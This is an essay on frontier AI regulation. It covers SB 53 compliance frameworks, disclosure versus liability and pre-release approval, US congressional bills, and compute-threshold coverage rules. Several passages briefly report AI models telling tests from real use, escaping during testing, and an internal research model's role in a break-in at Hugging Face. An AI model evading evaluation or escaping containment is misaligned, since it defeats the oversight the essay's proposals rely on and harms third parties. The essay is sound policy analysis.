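To comply with SB 53, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, instead of relying on its existing safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The new document is meant to satisfy "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where that approach goes further than the law. Anthropic made a similar division in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

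Parts of OpenAI's document are specific. It sorts models into three tiers for each of three kinds of risk: hacking, weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological), and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives a novice with some technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third tier for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI also admits that most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory and that it has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections.

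The document is much vaguer about what happens when a model reaches a tier. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but it doesn't define an acceptable level or tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and says it "may" ask outside experts for their views. An outsider could seldom prove that OpenAI had broken its commitments.

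SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI has named the new document as that framework. OpenAI could therefore depart from the more demanding Preparedness Framework without breaking this rule. It could still violate the ban on misleading statements if it falsely told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework.

A reasonable argument for having a voluntary policy separate from the binding document is that a company can try out ambitious or experimental rules without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. If everything had to go in a single binding document, the company's lawyers would probably remove the ambitious parts. But with two documents, the company is legally bound only by the less demanding set of promises, which weakens the claim that disclosure laws make companies keep their word.

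In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. Fortune reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law, called the framework's wording ambiguous, and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court would find it hard to punish a company for violating its own framework if the wording is ambiguous.

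The public can learn much less about incidents. Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover incident reports, the summaries about internal use, or reports from covered employees. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its schedule of official reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the date of the first yearly summary of incidents, which will contain only anonymised, combined information. The state has therefore had no duty to publish even the number of reports during the law's first year. Fines will be easier to see, because the attorney general must sue to collect them.

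### Why disclosure has supporters on several sides

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 legally requires practices that major companies already claim to follow, which makes competition between them fairer. This helps careful companies, because before the law a rival could publish the same promises and quietly ignore them to save time. Now the rival risks a lawsuit, and employees who report it have some protection.

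Disclosure also gives companies better information about each other. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors depends on evidence of what they are doing, and their frameworks and release reports would supply part of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint also requires early warning. SB 53 does less to provide that, because companies publish their reports at release and their reports on internal use are confidential. A company could race ahead internally without its rivals finding out until launch.

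Supporters differ somewhat on why disclosure is worthwhile. In his report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, mainly because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, put more weight on the evidence SB 53 could provide to later legislators.

The two reasons could lead to different advice in a few years. If the main problem is how quickly AI changes, a legislature should be slow to replace disclosure with fixed requirements while that pace continues, but if the main problem is a lack of evidence, it should act once it has the evidence. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last law on the subject. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

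The argument about speed is convincing when applied to the law's wording, because the law doesn't name a test, score or type of safeguard that could become outdated. But a company's answers can become outdated quickly, and the law only requires the company to review them once a year.

Disclosure laws also have political advantages. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that disliked SB 1047, calls SB 53 a better first step and says its value will depend on how the state carries it out. SB 53 leaves companies free to choose their own methods, so an organisation that usually opposes regulation can accept it, while people who want companies to change those methods object to it.

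### Why publicity may not be enough

In the two-firm example, suppose firm A skips the tests and openly admits it. Testing would be the better choice for A only if the publicity drove away enough customers to cut its market share from 70 percent to about 52 percent. A would then lose about 18 of the 20 points it gained by being faster.

Some business customers might react that strongly to a model that leaked their data, but they have less reason to when most of the danger falls on strangers. Investors, employees and legislators also read the reports, and a legislator who learns that a company skipped its tests can propose a stricter law. Passing it would take years, though, and firm A would keep its customers in the meantime. SB 53 doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so a company can race while fully complying with the law.

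The law can also discourage clear promises, because a company that tells the public more takes on more legal risk. A company that promises not to release a model until its filters stop 95% of test attacks breaks its framework if it releases one at 94%, while a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is very hard to break. New York's requirement for detail counters this incentive, and its new office could strengthen that requirement by specifying what a framework has to contain.

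SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from weakening its own safety rules when they become inconvenient. A developer could loosen a threshold on 1 June, release a model that depends on the change on 5 June, and publish the new framework on 1 July. Its transparency report on 5 June would have to summarise its tests and their results, so a careful reader might notice a mismatch with the published framework, but the model would already be on sale. SB 53 would also have allowed Anthropic's 2025 change to its ASL-3 security standard, because the company published the change and gave its reasons.

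These are strong objections to relying on disclosure alone, but weaker objections to making it the first law. To write a rule requiring good practice, governments would also need to know what companies do now, and companies have little reason to volunteer the unflattering parts.

### Signs of failure

Generic text is the easiest problem to spot. A reader can swap the company names in two frameworks and see whether any statement becomes false, or ask whether following the framework would have prevented any release the company wanted to make. If both answers are no, the company has complied with the disclosure requirement without committing itself to much.

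Outsiders can detect whether a company is changing its safety framework to suit its releases by comparing the dates of the changes and the releases. A single change shortly before a launch may have a good explanation, since companies often learn about their tests by using them. A pattern of changes that all loosen the rules would be much harder to explain, as would a series of companies each citing another's weaker framework as the reason for weakening their own.

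A lack of incident reports is more ambiguous. It could mean that the models are safe, that companies are not looking for problems, or that the legal definition excludes what they find. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 offer a rough check. If California's January summary contains no reports, either those incidents fell outside the definition or a company failed to report one. Because the law covers so few developers, officials may struggle to explain which of these happened without revealing whose incident it was.

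## Requiring approval before release, or payment after harm

Under a disclosure law, a firm in the two-firm example can skip its tests as long as it says so. Two stronger policies would change that choice. Pre-release approval keeps an untested model off the market, and liability makes the developer pay if its model does harm. Economists comparing the two usually start from *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

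Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether companies know more about the risks than a regulator does, whether they could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, since companies tend to know their own work best and courts act only after somebody is hurt. But a company that can't pay for the harm, or doesn't expect a lawsuit, has too little reason to be careful, so regulation works better in those cases.

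### What developers know and what checking costs

Frontier developers know how they trained their models and watch them work every day, so they know more about them than any official. They may still not know enough, as Anthropic found when its laboratory trial on biological weapons gave ambiguous results. Liability relies on the developer's estimate of the danger. If a developer thinks the chance of a disaster is 0.1% when it is 1%, it will count only a tenth of the expected damages, and no court will correct the estimate until the disaster happens. The developer with the most optimistic estimate will also tend to release first.

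Governments know more than companies about a few dangers, such as the secret design of nuclear weapons. A bill in Congress, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have required the Energy Department to offer both classified and standardised tests of AI systems. A regulator that tests every developer's models could also notice a problem that each company had seen only once.

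Shavell's point about running costs is a good argument against requiring approval for every product that uses AI, because officials would have to examine many thousands of harmless ones. It matters much less for frontier models, since a handful of companies release a few each year. A hundred evaluators at $500,000 each per year, including equipment, would cost $50 million a year, half the price of one $100 million training run.

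### Whether victims would sue

Some victims of AI can and do sue. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Her son's conversations were on record and were with one company's product.

An engineered outbreak would be much harder to trace. Investigators might never find the person who made the pathogen. If they did, they would have to establish which model the person had used and whether the plan would have failed without it. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no record of what people ask the model, so the evidence may not exist.

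What a victim has to prove also depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts have little experience deciding what that means for a frontier model. The frameworks that companies publish under disclosure laws could help judges by letting them compare a developer's precautions with its rivals'. Under strict liability, the company has to pay however careful it was, but the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm.

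Some people would still rather rely on courts than on regulators. Ball's draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), proposes to "clarify and reinforce the common law" to hold AI companies accountable, together with transparency rules and a three-year "learning period". Judges develop common law case by case and can adapt it as they learn, but they learn from harm that has already happened.

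### When a company can't pay

Suppose a firm in the two-firm example is negligent if it skips the tests, and has to pay for the damage if an accident follows. Each firm also owns 200 in assets outside this market, which it would still have if it lost its market share. If only firm A skips, the chance of an accident is 6%, and the damage of 1,000 would take all 200. A's expected payment is 6% of 200, or 12, which is less than the 16.8 it gains by skipping, so it still skips. Liability would stop A only if it had assets of at least 280. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause is called judgment-proof.

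If B skips as well, the chance of an accident is 10%. If victims would then take everything both firms own, A expects to lose 20 by skipping. That is more than 16.8, so A would rather test. With assets of 200 each, only one firm tests.

| Each firm's outside assets | What the firms do | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Below 168 | Both skip | 10% |
| Between 168 and 280 | One tests, the other skips | 6% |
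| Above 280 | Both test | 2% |

These figures rise if victims might lose in court. If the firm's rival tests and victims would win only half the time, the firm needs assets of 560 for liability to stop it from skipping testing. If the court also made victims prove that testing would have prevented the accident, only 4 of the 6 percentage points would count, and the firm would need 840.

The largest developers could now pay for some very large accidents. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market, in November 2026, which is many times SB 53's accident threshold of $1 billion. But no company could pay for a pandemic like COVID-19, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. A company's stock market value also depends largely on the profits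 investors expect, and a disaster could wipe those out just when the company needed the money.

Liability therefore gives the biggest companies a serious incentive to prevent accidents that cost billions, but only a weak one to prevent those that cost trillions. A start-up that adapts somebody else's published weights and has few assets has only a weak incentive to prevent accidents of any size. It can also take risks that a richer competitor would avoid, which gives it an advantage.

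### Making companies insure themselves

A government can make companies buy insurance against the harm they might do. If both firms in the example had to insure for the full 1,000, an insurer that knew A had skipped its tests would charge at least 60 (6% of 1,000). A would gain only 16.8 by skipping them, so it would test even if it owned nothing.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether A tested. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way. A then keeps the 16.8 and the insurer pays for the accident, so A has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

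Insurers also calculate premiums from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. They can't count on losses being spread out, as they are with house fires, because one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and other large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies. A law requiring insurance would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell it.

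The US makes the owners of nuclear reactors share the losses from a large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, which is also the legal limit on their liability. The pool gives each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants, and AI developers could be made to share losses in the same way. But Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about $190 billion, so the public would still bear most of the losses from an accident that large.

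In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a near miss costs 5 and happens ten times as often as a disaster that costs 1,000. If the company pays an extra 100 for each near miss, it pays the full expected cost of the disaster in advance, while it still has money. But the court would have to estimate the likelihood of a disaster that never happened. The extra 100 is also 20 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional.

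### How approval works

Requiring approval before release avoids the problem of firms that own too little to pay for the harm they cause. If neither firm in the example may release a model without testing it, both test, however little they own, and each has an expected payoff of 49 instead of 45.

The process starts when the developer submits a finished model with its own test results and a description of its safeguards. The regulator also needs a version without those safeguards, because that is what a thief would have. It also needs a rule for what counts as a new model, since developers change their products every few weeks and can't wait for approval each time.

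The regulator, or an outside body it trusts, then repeats some of the developer's tests and runs others the developer hasn't seen. The results will often be unclear, so the decision will depend on who has the burden of proof. A US drug company can't sell a medicine unless it shows that the medicine works and that the benefits outweigh the risks. An AI law could instead require the regulator to prove that a model is dangerous, which would let a developer release a model when the results are unclear. Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, leaned toward the first approach when she said in a press release from Representative Sara Jacobs' office that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use.

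The choice matters because tests pass some dangerous models and fail some safe ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models submitted are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would let 1 dangerous model through and block 4 dangerous models and about 9 or 10 safe ones, so about 70% of the blocked models would be safe. Blocking that many safe models is worth a few months of lost sales on each if a dangerous model could start an epidemic, but clearly not if the danger is only that a chatbot will be rude.

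A regulator could approve a model in stages, first for selected customers, much as Anthropic chose to do with Claude Mythos Preview, and then for everyone once the model had a good record. A developer that disagreed with a decision could appeal within the agency and then to a court. Ordinary appeals take many months, and the model might be out of date by then, so a right of appeal would be of little use unless the judges had a deadline.

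### The testing arrangement of August 2026

The US government already tests some models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this in August 2024 with what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump later signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, days before a group of House members published a large AI bill on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

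The White House finalised the framework for these tests in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still not public. Without the text, outsiders couldn't check which models the framework covered, how long a review could take, or what happened to a model that did badly.

The arrangement is legally voluntary but may be much less so in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would forbid a developer to release an advanced model without approval, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This is a passing judgment in one newsletter, but it is plausible. The government is a large customer for AI and controls technology exports, so a developer has good reasons not to ignore a request to wait.

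If so, developers bear many of the burdens of a licensing law without its protections. They can't show that they have met a published standard, and they have no obvious way to appeal. The public can't rely on the arrangement either, because a company willing to annoy the White House could refuse to take part.

### Three bills in Congress

The three bills of late 2026 would replace this arrangement with a law. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of the 269-page bill that House members published in June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the Act's original version, notes that the sponsors took only seven weeks to turn that part into a separate bill. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the revised FRONTIER Act with the two newer bills.

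| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What release depends on | The model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary doesn't block it | The government approves the model | The government doesn't block the model; no binding federal safety standards |
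| Direct limits on the pace of development | CAISI may set them | None | None |

Evaluators who work inside a company can see a model during training and talk to the people who built it, but they may come to share those people's view of it. The government would have to hire these evaluators in competition with companies that pay far more. Independent organisations could grow faster, but if developers choose and pay them, they have a reason to be lenient.

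The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would set no standard that models have to meet. Officials could therefore respond to a danger nobody had foreseen. But developers would struggle to predict their decisions, and officials would have to argue each case from the beginning.

The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. This difference matters because a developer may use its best model for months to write code and run experiments before selling it. Several of the intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 began in test environments, so a check at release would have come too late. Even a check before internal use might have missed some of them, since a model can escape during testing.

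The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model, a shared limit on research reduces risk far more than extra safety work does.

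Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a narrower limit. One of the principles for AI legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

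If a company produced a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would add at most 12% to each cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait would add 50% to 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its previous model during the wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the voluntary version to cost much.

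The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have a much simpler case against OpenAI under this rule than under negligence. The rule seems to fit misuse less well. If a user asks a model how to culture a pathogen and then uses the answer to attack someone, the attack is the user's action, and the model has done what it was told.

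Shavell concluded that governments should often combine safety standards with liability, and set a lower minimum standard than if they relied on regulation alone, because liability gives the most dangerous companies a reason to go beyond the minimum. That advantage disappears if approval protects a company from lawsuits. In the United States, the riskiest medical devices and brand-name drugs both need approval before sale, but only the device makers are largely immune from injury suits under state law. A sensible AI law would follow the rule for drugs, since a regulator that approves a model may have missed something the developer knew.

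The senators negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune also want to combine the two. Stan reports that their draft would include both a legal duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. Jacobs describes it as a power to act against "serious and immediate danger", which is a high bar when the evidence is unclear. Most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months, which would have meant June 2028 if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared. Even that date may be too early, because CAISI would first have to write the standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

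### Objections to approval

Opponents of requiring approval worry most about delay. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time. Delay also harms people whom the models would have helped. Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, writes that he went into AI because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research.

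More funding for the regulator can shorten delays. In 1992 Congress let the drug agency start charging companies fees to hire more reviewers, and government auditors found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. A law can also set a deadline for the regulator, but then it has to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI had to test each model before release but couldn't block it, and developers could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. If CAISI could test ten models a year and companies submitted twenty, companies would release half of them without a finished test. If developers had to wait instead, the queue would grow by ten models a year.

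The lack of a reliable safety test is a harder problem. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a regulator might approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence. The US aviation regulator approved a dangerous aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes then killed 346 people.

Supporters of approval can answer that developers already decide whether each model is safe enough, using the same imperfect tests, and that approval would only give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from a release. That justifies blocking a model that clearly fails a test or that its developer hasn't tested, but it doesn't justify certifying a model as safe because it passes. A law could avoid implying that approved models are certified safe by requiring the regulator to publish what it tested and what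 it could not rule out.

A government that can block models could use that power against companies it dislikes. It could hold up a model because the model gave unwelcome answers about the president, or because the company's owner had funded the other party's campaign. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the drug agency's scientists on sales of an emergency contraceptive to young teenagers, and a federal judge later called the decision "politically motivated". The temptation to interfere would be greater with AI models because they often discuss politics. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

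This is a strong reason to limit the power, for example by listing the dangers that justify a block, requiring written reasons, and letting a court review them within weeks. It is also a reason not to give the decision to a cabinet secretary, as the SAFE AI Act does, because the president can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will. But political misuse is a greater worry under the present arrangement. If officials can already persuade a company to hold a model back, they can do it without giving reasons or facing a judge. Liability is safer in this respect because judges and juries decide who pays.

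Requiring approval could also help companies that already dominate the market. An established developer can keep selling last year's approved model while a newcomer with nothing else to sell waits for its first decision. Compulsory insurance has a similar effect, because a rich company can get better terms or cover its own losses. Free government testing and a short deadline for decisions would reduce the newcomer's disadvantage, and any company able to fund the training of a frontier model can also pay its legal fees.

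Recent lobbying suggests that not every leading developer sees approval as a way to keep rivals out. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. A company that wanted to use strict licensing against its competitors would have written a tougher bill.

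## Deciding which companies and models are covered

Any law on frontier models has to define which developers must comply. If the definition is too broad, the regulator's few experts spend time on harmless products, and start-ups pay for lawyers they wouldn't otherwise need. If it is too narrow, a company can build a dangerous model without having any duties under the law.

A developer needs to know whether a law covers it before it starts training, because it reserves chips and plans its tests before then. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know this in advance when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. According to the statute's text in AGORA, the department should also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that people outside the company can check. A good definition should also be hard to evade and still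 cover the right models two years later, since a law can easily take that long to pass and take effect.

### Counting operations

Training compute is easy to estimate in advance. For large language models of the standard design, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

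Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust it. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was about this size, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

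| Training compute | Source of the line | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 | European Commission guidelines | Usually a general-purpose model if it generates language, images or video: documentation and copyright duties |
| Above 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of "systemic risk": notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| Above 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Basic disclosure and incident reports; a safety framework too if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |

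The example model is at 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a little over a third of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, shows that the 2026 amendment of the AI Act kept the EU threshold.

Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the chips reach. At half of their top speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 84 days to train the example model. Companies have to plan a project that large, so the Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main training run. A developer that expects to cross 10^25 operations has two weeks to notify the Commission.

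A law also has to define which operations count toward its threshold. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, left it unclear whether fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). SB 53 expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines also count the computing power a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it discards, but exclude safety tests and failed experiments. Excluding safety tests is sensible, because otherwise a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to test less.

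The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's line. This margin only helps a developer avoid the rules if its model is already close to the line. A company training the example model would have to cut almost three quarters of the training to get under it, and its rivals would probably end up with a better product.

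### How the line ages

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, if a law took two years to go from drafting to application, a model that took 10^25 operations to train at the start would take about 1.3 × 10^24 by the end. The estimate is uncertain, and their range of 5 to 14 months per halving means the computing power needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to 28 over two years.

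Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers. The model might reason for longer, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the revoked US order counts this computing power. In its example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. This extra computing is expensive to provide to millions of customers, which limits the problem for ordinary products, but somebody designing a weapon may need only a few good answers. Legislators can't easily count this computing power toward a threshold, because users often decide how much to use long after training is over.

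Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, is even harder for a compute threshold to handle. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, which is under both thresholds however capable the model is. If its teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the Commission's guidelines let the developer leave out the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher. The developer must still count the operations the teacher uses to generate private training data, at roughly two per parameter for each token. If the teacher wrote all 10 trillion tokens and the developer discarded none, this would add 8 × 10^24 operations, bringing the total to 9.8 × 10^24, still just under the EU's threshold.

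In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics competition, and a model with 235 billion scored 85.7%. The paper puts the large model's training compute at nearly 60,000 times the small one's, but that ratio seems to count only the distillation step. Both models had earlier gone through ordinary training on about 36 trillion tokens, and the large one uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so the full gap is closer to threefold. One mathematics test is also weak evidence about other abilities. Still, distillation clearly lets a developer reproduce some abilities with far less compute than they first required.

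New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before the governor's changes. That bill also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million. But training the 30-billion-parameter model would cost only about $2 million, assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at half its top speed, so the bill wouldn't have covered it. A lower limit would, but it would also cover many university projects. A regulator would also have to prove where the training data came from, which is difficult when a developer has collected answers from another company's model, as US security agencies accuse several Chinese companies of doing.

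### How many models cross it

Some capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, but rising training budgets push many others above it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by July 2024 one developer with a model available in the EU had officially reported passing 10^25 FLOP, and researchers estimated that a few others had also passed it. The figures below for April 2025 and the end of 2028 come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), and those for 2027 and 2030 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

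| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | Not given | Over 200 (61 to 528) |

These forecasts are from spring 2025 and mostly extend past trends. Epoch AI counts only notable models that developers have announced, and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model. Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months. A regulator could manage notices from a few dozen developers, but it would need far more staff to examine 165 models closely than to examine 30.

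Whether this is a reason to raise the line depends on which danger worries legislators. If they fear unprecedented abilities, the line should rise with the most advanced models, so that older ones are no longer covered. That doesn't work if they fear a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because a model that has it stays dangerous after better models appear. The AI Act ties its line to the most advanced models. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of these models, so a model could lose its systemic-risk status without becoming any safer.

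Outsiders also struggle to tell which models exceed a compute threshold. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes California's threshold. A regulator therefore depends on the developer's own count unless it can inspect the developer's records.

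### Capability, money, users and designation

Legislators could base coverage on what a model can do. This would cover a distilled model and exclude a large but harmless one. The AI Act does this in principle, since reaching 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. But the Commission still has to specify how to measure those capabilities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists work on systemic-risk criteria as a low priority for the year.

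Capability is also hard to know before training, and a developer can measure it badly on purpose. If a law covers only models that show dangerous skills on a test, a developer has a reason to run the test without the tools and extra attempts that would reveal the model's full ability. A capability test therefore works better as a second step, after a simpler rule has identified the developers that must run it.

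Company revenue is much easier to check, because accountants already audit it. SB 53 uses it to spare small firms the more expensive duties. Its $500 million limit counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid those duties by moving its research into a subsidiary. Legislators raised the limit from $100 million in response to opponents, according to the California Assembly. But revenue doesn't show how dangerous a company's models are. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would not have to publish a safety framework.

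A spending threshold would cover such a company. SB 1047 applied to models that exceeded both a computing threshold and a training cost of $100 million. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, calculated that cost using average cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half its peak speed, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million. If the price fell to $1.50, the same training would cost $84 million and the bill would no longer cover the model. Developers could also dispute which price to use.

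Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 that a law could instead look at a company's total yearly spending on AI research. Such a law could cover everything risky the company does, including its distilled models and internal experiments. SB 53's framework duty covers only a developer's frontier models, so it excludes a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if OpenAI made it. A company could label research as product development to stay below a spending threshold, and a newcomer that found a cheap method would not be covered. A spending threshold is still probably the best main test for duties about how a company runs its research, because the few companies near the frontier spend far more than a start-up could hide or a university could afford.

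The number of users matters for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. The AI Act includes it among the criteria for systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a large reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User numbers are a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since one user may be enough to cause an epidemic and a model used only internally has no customers. Companies also argue about whom to count. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fashion retailer Zalando argued in court that only some of its shoppers counted, but lost in September 2025.

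Finally, a regulator can name the models it wants to cover. The AI Act lets the Commission do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists some of the criteria, including a model's size, training data, benchmark results and market reach. The EU can use this power to cover the distilled model at 9.8 × 10^24. SB 53 has no equivalent, and legislators removed a power that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition.

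Designation is slow, though, because officials first have to notice the model, which may already be on sale. A developer can delay them by publishing few test results or by lobbying. Like a power to block releases, designation needs safeguards against political misuse. In the EU, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider its designation after six months.

The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the 10^25 FLOP line isn't among the most advanced. The Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason, since the company could remove them later. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Combining a compute line with exceptions for weak models above it and designation of strong ones below it is better than using a compute line alone. Ansari similarly considers compute thresholds useful for finding models that deserve a closer look, but not sufficient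 by themselves.

### Models used only inside the company

A law that applies to a model only when a company releases it can miss the company's most capable model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

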